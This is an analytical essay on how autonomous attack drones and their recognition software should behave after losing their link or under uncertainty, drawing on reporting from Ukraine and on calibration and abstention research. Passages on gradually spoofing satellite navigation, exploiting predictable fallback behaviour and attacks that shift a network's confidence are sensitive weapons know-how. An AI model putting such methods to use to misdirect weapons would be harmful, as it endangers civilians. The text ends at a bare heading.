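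Russia's Shahed attack drones seem to have found and attacked targets on their own after losing their radio link. On 2 December 2026, 29 jet-powered drones attacked Kyiv and its suburbs, killing at least nine people, injuring nearly 50, and damaging apartment buildings, the opera house and the German embassy. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) cites Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian presidential adviser, who said that a Shahed that loses remote guidance normally searches for a target until its fuel runs out. That day, by his account, Ukrainian jamming had blocked both satellite navigation and radio control, so the drones switched to a different procedure and used onboard systems to find and attack targets. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* quotes Beskrestnov as saying that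 they were hitting the city practically "at random".

This is one official's interpretation, made that day, of where the drones fell, and some may have hit their intended targets. If the official is right, losing the link changed which buildings were at risk but did not stop the attack or return the drones to their planned targets. Ukraine's jamming may have protected the places Russia had chosen but put others in danger. If the drones had disarmed by default when they lost guidance, Russia would have made fewer strikes and people whom no commander had decided to attack would have been spared, although falling wreckage would still have been dangerous.

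### The commander's intent argument

People who favour continuing point to enemy jamming. An article in War on the Rocks argues that where the link and satellite navigation are unreliable, a drone needs "enough onboard intelligence to fend for itself". It cites Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon policy official, who said the war in Ukraine had shown both the usefulness of AI-enabled weapons and "their necessity". If a weapon stops whenever the enemy jams it, jamming becomes a cheap and reliable defence. The weapon would work only against weak opponents, though an army needs it most against strong ones.

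Matthew Corbett, an American intelligence officer, developed the idea in a 2025 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. Commanders already tell subordinates what an operation must achieve and which tasks matter most, so that they can act without orders when the plan or the radio fails. Corbett would give drones a version of this "commander's intent". Before launch, the unit would load a list of key tasks, areas to search and kinds of equipment to look for, and the drone would follow it if it lost contact with its operator.

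A drone can carry its limits with it in the same way. The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* describes commanders granting permissions that range from observing an area to destroying targets in an area with no civilians. The commander remains responsible in both cases.

Corbett's example is more cautious than the slogan suggests. Enemy jamming isolates a group of drones, which may be armed. They continue their mission without firing. They fly to their assigned areas, look for the listed equipment and work out its position, then fly back towards their operators until the link returns and report. Corbett leaves the use of weapons without explicit human approval to existing policy and calls it a matter of debate. He makes a good case that a jammed drone should stay useful, but a much weaker case that it should attack.

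The comparison with soldiers is also limited because a drone may have no way to recognise why its task list no longer fits the situation. A cut-off platoon that finds a school where it expected a command post can work out that its commander would not want it to attack.

Burak Oktenli, also writing for the Modern War Institute in 2026, answers the objection that caution would give an enemy a sanctuary. Oktenli argues that leaving a weapon its full permissions when its evidence is poor "simply converts uncertainty into permission" and does not defeat jamming. A drone should lose only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed, so it could lose permission to attack and still navigate, keep watching the target, relay data or go home. On that principle, a drone that is 300 metres from a tank and has a clear view of it need not stop its attack just because its radio link breaks, but it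 should stop if it also loses sight of the tank.

In an April 2026 paper, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that lost communications are the strongest operational case for autonomy, but objects that they also remove any chance of recalling the weapon. The group proposes a law giving people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous attack. This would do little when the radio link is lost, because the drone could not receive the operator's decision.

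### How long an approval lasts

A pilot who marks a target is approving an attack on the scene as it is at that moment, but the scene keeps changing after the link fails. The table shows how far a person walking at 5 km/h and a vehicle driving at 64 km/h could travel before the drone arrives, again assuming the drone flies at 25 metres per second.

| Link lost | Time to impact | Person on foot | Vehicle |
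|---|---|---|---|
| 300 metres from the target | 12 seconds | 17 metres | 210 metres |
| 1.5 kilometres from the target | 60 seconds | 83 metres | 1.1 kilometres |
| 20 kilometres from the target | 13 minutes | 1.1 kilometres | 14 kilometres |

Image tracking solves part of this problem, because it can follow a vehicle that drives a kilometre in a minute as long as the camera stays on it. People near the target are harder to account for. Anyone within 83 metres could walk to it in 60 seconds, and a circle of that radius covers about three football pitches. A road that was empty when the pilot last saw it may therefore not be empty a minute later. The situation can also change without the target moving, if its crew climbs out to surrender or medics arrive, and a tracker that compares shapes will still follow it.

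Let p₀ be the operator's confidence, at the moment of approval, that the strike is justified, and p* the confidence that the cost rule requires. Suppose there is a small, constant chance r each second that something happens to make the strike wrong. Confidence then falls as p₀ × e^(−rt), and the approval should expire after

T = ln(p₀ / p*) / r

seconds. If the operator is 98% sure and the threshold is 95.2% (the planned strike near civilians, before rounding), an r of one in a thousand gives an approval that lasts 29 seconds. That would cover the last 300 metres through a local jammer, but not a full minute. On an empty stretch of front where r is one in ten thousand, it lasts nearly five minutes. An operator who was only 95% sure to begin with had no margin, and the drone should not have started its attack.

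These rates are invented, and real ones would be hard to measure. A commander could at least rank places by their likely rate, which would be higher at a market than in a minefield. The formula also assumes that the drone cannot detect changes, but an approval could last longer if the drone had a camera that reliably recognised a bus or a crowd. The expiry time is easy to enforce because a drone can count seconds without a radio link, a satellite signal or a view of the target.

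## Experiments on whether a machine's confidence falls when it should

A drone can count seconds reliably, but it is harder for its software to judge how likely it is that the vehicle on camera is a tank. Any default that begins when confidence drops below a set level depends on that judgment. Recognition software usually relies on a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples. The network gives each possible label a probability, and engineers treat the highest one as its confidence. This process does not guarantee that the figure matches how often the network is right.

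### How researchers measure calibration

To measure calibration, testers run the network on images whose correct labels they know, group its answers by stated confidence, and check what share of each group is right. The figures below are invented.

| Stated confidence | Images | Right answers | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 110 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
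| 95% | 500 | 450 | 90% | 5 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps and weights each by its share of the images:

0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5 points.

An average can hide the errors that matter most in a weapon. In the bottom row, the network made 50 mistakes where its stated confidence implied 25. A weapon with a 95% threshold, the figure given in the first section for a planned strike near civilians, would act on all 500 of those answers, although only 90% were right. For high-risk uses, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) suggests also looking at the largest gap between confidence and accuracy, which here is 10 points.

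A confidence score has to be well calibrated and also lower for wrong answers than for right ones. If half the vehicles in a test are tanks, software that reports "50% tank" for every vehicle is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing targets.

### When refusing is the better choice

The standard rule for refusing to classify comes from C. K. Chow, and *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) traces it to 1957. Let an error cost 1 and a refusal cost d. If the top probability is p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. Refusing is cheaper when 1 − p is greater than d, so the system should refuse when

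p < 1 − d.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty for refusing to answer, d, is 0.2 of the penalty for an error. The system then answers only when its confidence is above 80%. It should answer whether the true probability of being right is 88% or 96%, so calibration matters most near the threshold. With only two labels, the top probability never drops below 50%, so a system should never refuse if the penalty for refusing is more than half the penalty for an error.

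Chow's rule in this form treats all errors as equally bad, which is wrong for a weapon. The cost rule from the first section can supply the missing part, with p now the probability that the target is hostile, W the loss from a wrongful attack and M the loss from a missed one. If h is the cost of holding, then holding is best when

h / M < p < 1 − h / W.

For the planned strike, W is 20 and M is 1. If the penalty for holding is 0.2, the drone should abort when its confidence is below 20%, attack when it is above 99% and hold in between. If the penalty is 0.5, the range for holding narrows to 50% to 97.5%. At a penalty of about 0.95, that range disappears, leaving only the original threshold of 95%.

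All of this assumes the probabilities are right. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

### Acting less often to make fewer mistakes

Raising the confidence threshold for acting makes a system act less often and, if its confidence tracks its accuracy, err less often when it does act. Ortiz (2026) measured this in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* by having Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, answer 300 multiple-choice questions about video clips and state its confidence each time.

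| Minimum confidence | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 23.6% | 23 |
| 71% | 63.7% | 9.4% | 6 |
| 92% | 17.3% | 1.9% | 0.3 |

Which row is best depends on the costs. If one error is as bad as fewer than two refusals, the system should answer everything. The middle row is best when an error is as bad as about two to eight refusals, and the strictest row above that. (The strictest row rests on a single error in 52 answers, so its error rate is very uncertain.)

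Ortiz then cut the evidence from up to 18 video frames per clip to 6. The model's average stated confidence fell only from 83% to 80%, and Ortiz concludes that the model does not "know when it does not know". That seems too strong for this part of the experiment. The error rate rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%, so confidence should have fallen by only about four points. At the 71% threshold the model answered fewer questions, and the error rate among its answers stayed at about 9%.

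A second test supports Ortiz better. The model was shown only the first half of each clip, and its confidence was calculated from the probabilities it assigned to each answer. Accuracy fell by five points, from 82.4% to 77.3%, while average confidence fell by one point. The model was already overconfident, and losing half the clip nearly doubled the gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

### Overconfident networks, 2017 to 2019

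Guo and colleagues made overconfidence a central concern of the field in 2017. They found that the confidence of a small network of an older design roughly matched its accuracy, while a much deeper and more accurate network was far too confident. When the deeper network sorted photographs into 100 categories, its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 16.5 percentage points.

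A simple correction called temperature scaling reduced that to 1.3 points. The network produces a raw score for each label before turning the scores into probabilities, and the correction divides all the raw scores by one constant. If two labels have scores of 4 and 1, the first gets a probability of 95%. Dividing both scores by 2 lowers that to 82%. The top label stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Engineers choose the constant by testing the network on images left out of its training.

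The method assumes that later images will resemble those test images. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a network was trained on and those it meets in use. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested the effects of such shifts by distorting photographs in 80 ways, using 16 types of distortion at five strengths each. The table gives expected calibration errors for networks sorting small photographs into ten categories.

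| Method | Median distortion | Worst quarter of distortions |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.7 points | 28.8 points or more |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 points | 18.0 points or more |
| Average of ten separately trained networks | 3.7 points | 11.0 points or more |

Temperature scaling still helped here, but its constant is chosen on clear images and does not change when the images get worse. Ensembles, which average several networks, performed best. In a harsher test, networks trained on handwritten digits had to classify images that were not digits, so no answer could be right. Most of the methods still gave confident answers.

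### Newer networks, and cloud seen from above

The 2017 finding no longer holds for every network. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner found in *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) that several newer networks are underconfident on familiar photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86% of the time and had a calibration error of 9.4 points, mostly because its confidence was too low. Distorting the images lowered the newer networks' accuracy but reduced their calibration error.

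Part of that improvement comes from two errors cancelling out. Distortion tends to make a network overconfident, which offsets any underconfidence it began with. Temperature scaling removes that initial underconfidence, so it no longer offsets the effect of distortion. For a newer network called EVA, the correction made calibration 3.4 points worse on the most distorted images. An engineer who tuned such a network on clear images before deployment could therefore make it more dangerous in fog.

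Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 networks on eight tasks to study real changes, such as new hospital scanners and new locations. Ensembles again did well. For a single network, adding a few images unrelated to the task when tuning the correction helped most. But better calibration after a shift often meant worse calibration on familiar images. If the result is some unnecessary caution on clear days, that trade-off could be acceptable for a drone that can safely hold, but less so for a ship's last-defence gun.

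*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) used the images closest to what a drone sees. It tested 16 networks, half of them trained in advance on satellite or aerial imagery, on overhead pictures with simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% under moderate cloud and 15% under the heaviest cloud, which covered the whole picture.

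Accuracy fell under heavy cloud, as expected when the building can't be seen, but confidence did not fall with it. Average calibration error rose from about 4 points on clear images to between 32 and 82 points under the heaviest cloud, depending on the network. Temperature scaling and ensembles could not correct this. A third method roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. Refusing low-confidence answers did not solve the problem either, because many of the wrong answers had high confidence.

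Networks trained on overhead imagery became more overconfident than those trained on everyday photographs. On the images whose internal representation had changed most, they made confident mistakes more than twice as often. Lehmann and colleagues hypothesize that this training rewards a network for ignoring disturbances, so its confidence hardly reacts to them. Choosing the best-calibrated network on clear images doesn't help much, because the networks' calibration rankings on clear and cloudy images were almost unrelated. A separate cloud detector might help more, since detecting cloud requires no knowledge of what lies beneath it.

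### Ships missing from the training data

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of software that identifies targets in radar images, says such systems should cope with unfamiliar target types, new imaging conditions and jamming. Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, tested the first two using six networks and two collections of satellite radar images of cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels. In one experiment, they left a ship type out of training and checked whether the system was less certain about it.

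The tests compared ordinary confidence with a distance score, which measures how far the network's internal description of an image lies from the average for each known type. The percentages below are the chance that each measure rates an unfamiliar ship as more doubtful than a familiar one. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Missing type | Image resolution | Ordinary confidence | Distance score |
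|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo ship | About 1.5 metres | 62.9% | 59.6% |
| Fishing vessel | About 1.5 metres | 42.1% | 66.3% |
| Tanker | About 1.5 metres | 42.5% | 87.9% |
| Cargo ship | About 20 metres | 45.8% | 57.9% |
| Fishing vessel | About 20 metres | 75.0% | 82.9% |
| Tanker | About 20 metres | 58.4% | 48.0% |

In three of the six cases, ordinary confidence was worse than chance at telling unfamiliar ships from familiar ones, and tended to be higher for the unfamiliar ones. The distance score was excellent for tankers in the sharper images but useless in the coarser ones. These figures overstate how well either method would work in practice, because each is the best result among six networks, and a navy would have to choose its network before knowing which would do best. Awais and colleagues recommend distance scores as the main signal of unfamiliar objects. It is reasonable to prefer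 them to ordinary confidence, but a weapon could not rely on either alone.

Ordinary confidence fails here because the network must choose among the labels it knows. A network that has learned only cargo ships and fishing vessels will label a tanker as one or the other, and if the tanker looks much like a cargo ship, it will give "cargo ship" a high probability. The same could happen with the school buses in Trumbull's example if the developers had never included a bus in the training data.

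In the second experiment, networks trained on one collection were tested on the other. One network, trained on the coarser images, labelled 64.5% of the ships in the sharper set correctly because it called almost every ship a cargo ship, and most of them were. Its average accuracy across the three types was 33.3%, the same as guessing. Likewise, software that calls everything a tank would score well on a test field full of tanks.

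### A robot that acts or defers

In *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026) asked when a confidence score improves a robot's choice between acting and falling back on a default. Their software recognised human activities from video and body sensors in three sets of recordings, with accuracies of about 46%, 64% and 97%. The robot acted if its uncertainty was below a threshold and otherwise deferred.

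The researchers first trained weaker versions of the software on less data. Below an accuracy of about 33%, 58% or 70%, depending on the recordings, confidence was a poor and unstable guide to which answers were wrong. A confidence threshold therefore offers little protection when a system is bad at its task.

Above that point, the method of calculating uncertainty hardly mattered. On the middle set of recordings, seven uncertainty scores led to the same choice between acting and deferring at least 97.8% of the time. The threshold for acting mattered much more. Acting on only the most confident tenth of the answers cut the error rate from 36.5% to 19.9%, so about one in five of those answers was still wrong.

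The researchers then simulated a robot that had to go left, right or straight through a narrow passage. As they let it act on its own more often, its collision rate rose from 7% to 35%. In most runs, the robot waited safely when it deferred. When they made it drive straight on instead, collisions and costs rose substantially. This is a rare direct comparison of holding with continuing, but the simulation matched activities to directions arbitrarily and made waiting safe by design. The robot may resemble a drone circling far from enemy fire, but not a ship with a missile approaching, because the ship cannot wait safely.

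The software's confidence scores failed on unfamiliar activities here too. On the middle set, they averaged 74% for activities missing from its training and 66% for those it had learned.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction replaces a neural network's single answer with a set of possible labels and guarantees how often the set includes the correct one. Suppose engineers want the set to include the correct label at least 90% of the time and have 99 test images with known labels. For each image, they note the probability the network gave to the correct label. They rank these probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 90th, which might be 8%. In use, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 8%. If the network gives a new object 70% for tank, 20% for truck, 6% for bus and 4% for car, the set is "tank or truck". A weapon designed to be cautious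 would attack only when every label in the set was a military target.

The guarantee holds for any network, even a badly calibrated one, but it applies only to the average over all cases. If nine objects in ten are tanks and the rest are buses, the sets could include the right label for about 94.4% of the tanks and only half of the buses and still meet the 90% target.

It also depends on an assumption called exchangeability, which means that the new cases and the test cases must be alike enough that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Combat breaks this assumption when the enemy brings new vehicles, paints old ones or moves in bad weather. Video also breaks it because each frame closely resembles the next. An enemy may also attack the system's confidence deliberately. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that no guarantee can cover every possible shift unless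 engineers make further assumptions or let the system decline to act on some inputs.

In *Beyond Confidence*, Kumar, Darabi and colleagues (2025) combine both ideas for self-driving vehicles and similar machines. Their system has one threshold for building the set of labels, aimed at 90%, and a second for refusing to predict. They tested it on two collections of photographs and one of three-dimensional shapes like those that lidar, a laser scanner, records. They then added simulated rain, fog, snow and motion blur at five strengths.

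The system refused more often as conditions worsened. In the smaller photograph collection, which has 100 categories, motion blur raised the refusal rate from 27% to 58%. For the lidar shapes, refusals reached 46% in the heaviest rain. The paper's headline rise from 13.5% to 63.4% combines the lowest lidar figure with the highest photograph figure, so no single test produced it. The average set of labels also grew, from about 2 to 7 in the smaller collection and from 9 to 21 in the larger one. A weapon could not base an attack on a set of 21 labels, even though the set may well contain the right one.

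The share of sets containing the right label fell below the 90% target under some shifts. Under motion blur, it fell from 92.3% to 77.2% in the smaller collection. The researchers call the lidar result robust because the share stayed above 84.5%, but a share above 84.5% can still be below the target.

A separate weakness is that Kumar and colleagues choose the refusal threshold by maximising the rate of justified refusals minus the rate of unnecessary ones, which gives the two rates equal weight. The weights should be very different for a planned strike near civilians, so a weapon would need a threshold based on the consequences of its own errors.

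### When few of the objects are hostile

Confidence scores that are perfectly calibrated in a test can still mislead in the field. Suppose a test uses equal numbers of hostile and harmless objects, and 95% of the objects that score 95% are hostile. That is 19 hostile objects for each harmless one, so a hostile object is 19 times as likely as a harmless one to get that score.

Now suppose that only one object in a hundred is hostile in the area where the weapon operates. Before the software looks, the odds are 1 to 99. The score multiplies them by 19, which gives 19 to 99, and the probability is

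19 / (19 + 99) = 16%.

The software is no worse than it was in the test, just as Trumbull's drone was no worse in a town full of buses.

| Share of objects that are hostile | Real meaning of a test score of 95% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99.4% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

For the ship in the first section that might be facing an airliner, the threshold for firing was 83%. A crew that trusted the reported 95% would fire, but it would hold if it knew the real figure was 16%. If a mistake would kill only two aircrew, the threshold was 3%, so the crew should fire in either case.

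To be 95% sure that an object is hostile when only one in a hundred is, the weapon would need a test score of about 99.95%, which allows roughly one error in 1,900 cases. Testers would need about 5,600 cases with scores that high, and no errors among them, to be 95% confident that the error rate was that low. They would also have to repeat the tests for fog, darkness and any other condition that changes the images.

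Software can make the correction with one multiplication if someone supplies the share of hostile objects. In combat nobody knows that share well, and it can change within minutes, as when an attack begins while a carrier is landing its jets. An estimate suited to quiet periods would make the weapon too slow to fire during an attack, while one suited to an attack would endanger the returning jets. The calculation also assumes that hostile and harmless objects each look as they did in the test.

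### Combining frames and sensors

A confidence score calculated separately for each video frame can flicker. The target vehicle turns slightly, sunlight catches the windscreen, or the image blurs, and the score moves from 93% to 96% and back. With a threshold of 95%, the weapon would gain and lose permission to attack several times a second.

Attacking as soon as a single frame appears to show a target is especially risky. Suppose a harmless truck has a 1% chance of being misidentified as a target in any one frame, and the camera takes 30 frames a second. If the frames were independent, the chance of at least one misidentification within ten seconds would be 95%. Successive frames are similar, which lowers that figure, but the risk would still grow the longer the camera observed the truck.

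A better method combines the evidence from successive frames. Suppose a hostile vehicle is three times as likely as a harmless one to produce each frame. If one vehicle in a hundred is hostile, the odds start at 1 to 99 and each frame multiplies them by three. After seven frames, about a quarter of a second, the probability that the vehicle is hostile is 96%. The weapon can attack when this probability is above an upper limit, abort when it is below a lower one and hold in between, as in the version of Chow's rule above.

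But that calculation also treats the frames as independent. If a pole beside the truck looks like a gun barrel in the first frame, it will probably look like one in the next six. Seven such frames might provide only as much evidence as two independent ones, in which case the justified probability is 8%, not the 96% the software reports. Another look from a new angle gives a drone more information than another hundred frames from the same place. Kumar and colleagues leave both dependence between frames and the combining of sensors to future work.

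Several sensors can share an error, as two Patriot batteries may have done in 2003. Suppose a camera and an infrared sensor each misidentify 5% of vehicles. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about the same vehicle only 0.25% of the time. Now suppose that one vehicle in a hundred fools both, perhaps because it is a decoy with a heater inside. Each sensor still has an error rate of 5%, but both are now wrong 1.2% of the time, nearly five times as often. A third sensor that the same decoy fools lowers this only to 1.0%, and adding more sensors with that weakness cannot bring it below 1%.

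Cross-checking therefore helps only to the extent that the sensors make different mistakes. Two networks trained on the same mislabelled pictures can agree on a wrong answer, and a navigation error can point a camera and a radar at the same wrong vehicle. Measuring one network's uncertainty in several ways adds even less, since the seven scores in the robot study nearly always led to the same decision. Testers can detect the problem by counting how often the sensors are wrong together instead of multiplying their separate error rates.

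Little calibration data for fielded weapons is public. The published figures for guided drones in Ukraine are mostly hit rates, which don't show whether a drone's stated confidence matched its accuracy. In a neighbouring civilian field, Lehmann and colleagues checked 152 papers presenting neural networks for satellite and aerial imagery, and none reported a calibration measure. Without calibration data, an outsider who learns that a weapon attacks only above 95% confidence cannot tell how often it will attack the wrong target.

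## Enemies who cause the doubt: jamming, spoofing and the return of permission to fire

Cloud and worn-out sensors make a weapon unsure by accident, but an enemy can do it deliberately, at a chosen moment, after studying how the weapon responds. The best-known case involved an unarmed surveillance drone. On 4 December 2011, Iran announced that it had taken electronic control of an American RQ-170 Sentinel, which the CIA was flying from Afghanistan, and had landed it more or less intact 140 miles inside Iran. The aviation news service AIN (2012) reports that Washington admitted only to having "lost contact" with an aircraft, and that Iran refused President Obama's request to return it.

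### What may have happened to the RQ-170

An unnamed Iranian engineer gave the fullest version of Iran's claim in the Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. According to the engineer, Iranian specialists first jammed the drone's link to its operators, which forced it on to autopilot. They then supplied false satellite positions, so that the autopilot landed the drone in Iran while its navigation system showed its base in Afghanistan. The engineer said the drone damaged its underside because the two places differed in height by a few metres.

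American officials blamed a malfunction, and one told Fox News the claim was "ludicrous". But they did not explain how Iran got the drone intact.

Outside experts disagreed. Robert Densmore, a former US Navy electronic warfare specialist, told the Monitor that even modern military satellite navigation was vulnerable and that sending a drone off course this way was "certainly possible". Todd Humphreys, who led a navigation laboratory in Texas, found the claim hard to believe because the drone probably used encrypted military signals. The Aviationist's *Captured U.S. stealthy drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (2011) also objected that an automatic landing needs a matching runway direction and a clear approach as well as the right height. It added that an RQ-170 that lost its link was supposed to circle until the link came back or its fuel ran out, not to land.

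If The Aviationist is right about the circling, Iran may not have needed false positions, because it could have brought the drone down by jamming the link until the fuel ran out. But it's unclear how a pilotless jet with empty tanks came down nearly whole. In Fox News' *Iran Hijacked Spy Drone With GPS Hack?* (2015), the analyst Stephen Trimble thought Iran's jamming equipment suited the task, but also that the drone might have malfunctioned and run out of fuel. The public evidence doesn't settle whether jamming, spoofing or a malfunction brought the drone down.

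Humphreys's team did show that the second half of the claim is possible with a civilian aircraft. WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012) describes a June 2012 test on an $80,000 helicopter drone hovering 50 feet above a missile range. From about half a mile away, the team sent counterfeit satellite signals that made the drone appear to be drifting upwards. Its autopilot corrected by descending, even though the drone's altimeter and motion sensors provided other evidence about its height, and a safety pilot took over just before it would have hit the ground. The test used unencrypted civilian signals, so it is weak evidence about whether Iran could have fooled a military receiver.

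Iran's account, whether or not it is true, describes a workable way to exploit a fallback. Losing the link triggers a known response, which relies on data that the enemy can forge. The drone's operators would have noticed the lost link within seconds, but the autopilot would not have detected that its position was wrong.

If the RQ-170 had destroyed itself after losing its link for a long time, Iran would have had wreckage to study instead of an intact aircraft. But the same rule would also destroy drones whose links were about to recover, at a reported $6 million each.

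*Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) reports a simpler version of the same exploit, described by a Ukrainian unit. Some Russian drones respond to jamming by turning back to where they last had a stable signal, then move forward again when the jamming stops. By switching the jamming on and off, the unit can keep a drone circling until it runs out of fuel. An enemy that can predict and trigger a weapon's default response can in effect command the weapon to carry it out.

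### Drones sent to the wrong country

Jamming drowns out a satellite signal, and a receiver can usually detect the loss. Spoofing replaces the signal with a false one that the receiver accepts, so the weapon does not become unsure. A default that applies only when the weapon is unsure can therefore respond to jamming but not to successful spoofing.

In 2024, Ukraine began diverting large numbers of Russia's Shahed attack drones this way. The figures below come from Ukraine's military, as reported by Vakulina (2024) in *Lost and spoofed* and, for the attack of 26 November, by UNITED24 Media.

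| Attack in 2024 | Drones launched | Shot down | Lost or diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 October | 105 | 78 | 23 (22%) |
| 26 November | 188 | 76 | 95 (51%) |
| Night of 1–2 December | 110 | 52 | 50 (45%) |

Some of the "lost" drones may have been cheap decoys that failed on their own, so these percentages probably overstate the effect of spoofing. But independent counts from Belarus support the trend. Monitors there recorded 9 Russian drones entering the country in July 2024, 49 in October and 151 in November.

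John Hardie, an analyst quoted by Vakulina, explained that spoofers move a drone off course gradually. A sudden jump would probably be easier to detect. A weapon that loses its satellite signal can estimate its position from its own movements, but Kyiv Post's *Kyiv Bets on Low-Cost EW 'Lima' to Spoof Russian Drones* puts the error at about 2 kilometres for every 100 flown. After 100 kilometres, a satellite position 10 kilometres from the weapon's own estimate should set off an alarm. If the satellite position is only a kilometre away, the difference looks like ordinary drift, and the software will correct the good estimate to match the false signal. Comparing the two positions therefore limits how far a spoofer can move a weapon unnoticed.

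Russia responded with antennas that filter out false signals. The share of all Shahed-type drones that hit something rose from 3% in January 2025 to 17% in December, according to Anokhin's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026). Anokhin credits the antennas for part of the rise, along with shorter routes and onboard cameras that let operators steer the drones.

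Ukraine then improved its spoofing. *Ukrainian electronic warfare system Lima has downed 26 Kinzhal missiles* (Hubina, 2026) reports the maker's claim that its Lima system diverted more than 10,000 drones and 33 cruise missiles in the first three months of 2026. The unit that operates Lima says it has stopped 58 of the 59 Kinzhals that Russia fired at the sites the unit protects. Kinzhals are very fast missiles launched from aircraft. The head of electronic warfare for Ukraine's ground forces gave the Kyiv Independent the same figure. These sources all have an interest in the system's success. The Air Force had counted only 86 Kinzhals fired in the four years to February 2026, so the claim can be true only if Russia aimed a large share of them at this unit's sites.

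According to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine may have solved its Russian Kinzhal missile problem*, Russian weapons can navigate in several ways but use satellite navigation whenever it is available. This makes sense in peacetime because satellite navigation is more accurate, but in war the weapon ends up relying most on the source its enemy can most easily corrupt.

A diverted weapon still lands somewhere. NV's *Ukraine manages to intercept Russian ballistic missiles with cheaper Lima EW* cites a Wall Street Journal account in which two ballistic missiles heading for a government building in Kyiv fell into the Dnipro river instead. An expert told Kyiv Post that a Shahed without a signal follows its compass, and that wind can push it 5 kilometres off course for every 100 it flies. One that turned round this way hit a high-rise in the Russian city of Belgorod.

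Ukraine's own drones have also strayed, entering Estonian airspace 39 times by early December 2026. Six came down in the country, one on a power station's chimney. *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reports that the defence minister listed Russian electronic interference as one possible cause, along with damage from air defences and mistakes in setting routes. On one night in November, at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states and set off warnings that covered Kaunas, a city of 300,000 (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*).

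A rule that disarmed a drone outside its approved area would prevent some of this harm if the drone calculated its position correctly, but a spoofed drone may place itself on course when it isn't. A limit on flying time, like the limits on old sea mines, would still work, because falsifying the drone's position does not necessarily change its internal clock. The designers would have to keep that clock independent of the navigation satellites, which also supply the time.

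### Changing the confidence but not the answer

Enemies can also attack the software that recognises targets. Most research on such attacks tries to change the software's answer, for example by making a network label a tank as a bus. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) changed the network's confidence without changing its answer. They slightly altered digital photographs, including pictures of German traffic signs, and tested two common types of network. In some tests the attacker knew the network's inner workings, while in others the attacker could only submit images and read the results, but still needed few attempts.

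They tried four attacks: lowering confidence, raising it, randomising it, and a combination that raises it for wrong answers and lowers it for right ones. All but the second drove calibration error to very high values, while accuracy stayed the same. For the combined attack they also proved a maximum. If a network is right a fraction q of the time and chooses among K labels, the attack can produce a calibration error of up to

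1 − q/K.

A network that is 90% accurate with 100 labels could reach 99 points, more than the heaviest cloud caused in the overhead-image tests. An equally accurate network with only two labels could reach 55 points.

Average calibration error is a poor guide to danger here. The same network has 100 labels and is right 90% of the time. If an attacker lowers its confidence to 1% on every image, the calibration error is 89 points and the weapon would not fire at all, which protects the enemy's tanks without a jammer. If the attacker raises its confidence to 100% on every image, the error is only 10 points, but this attack is worse for a planned strike near civilians because all of the network's mistakes would pass a 95% threshold.

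The researchers tested a wide range of defences. Some train the network on altered images, and others correct its confidence afterwards. They also designed one of each kind for these attacks, and still found "significant limitations". Their new correction, compression scaling, raises low confidence scores because they reason that a good network is usually right and that attacks do most damage by lowering its confidence. That might suit software that sorts photographs, but in a weapon that holds fire when its confidence is low, it would turn justified doubt into permission to fire.

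*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) points out that an attack on confidence evades detection because the predicted labels do not change, and that methods which protect accuracy leave calibration exposed. An attacker could also get a system taken out of service by distorting the calibration measurements its owners monitor. An army could then ground a type of drone that still recognises targets accurately.

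These experiments altered digital files, so their results probably apply only partly on the battlefield. An enemy usually cannot edit the image inside a drone's computer. It would have to change the vehicle's appearance or put something between the vehicle and the camera, and the alteration would have to keep working as distance, angle and light changed. The enemy would also need to study the software, though crashed drones make that easier. Ukraine's Lima team already examines debris from Russian weapons to improve its spoofing.

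On the other hand, the experiments allowed only small changes to each picture, a limit an army doesn't have. Smoke, netting and a wooden tank are crude, but they change what the camera sees far more than the researchers did, so a guarantee that covers only small alterations would not apply to them. The experiments are best taken as proof that the weakness exists, not as an estimate of how often an enemy could use it.

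### If doubt always means abort

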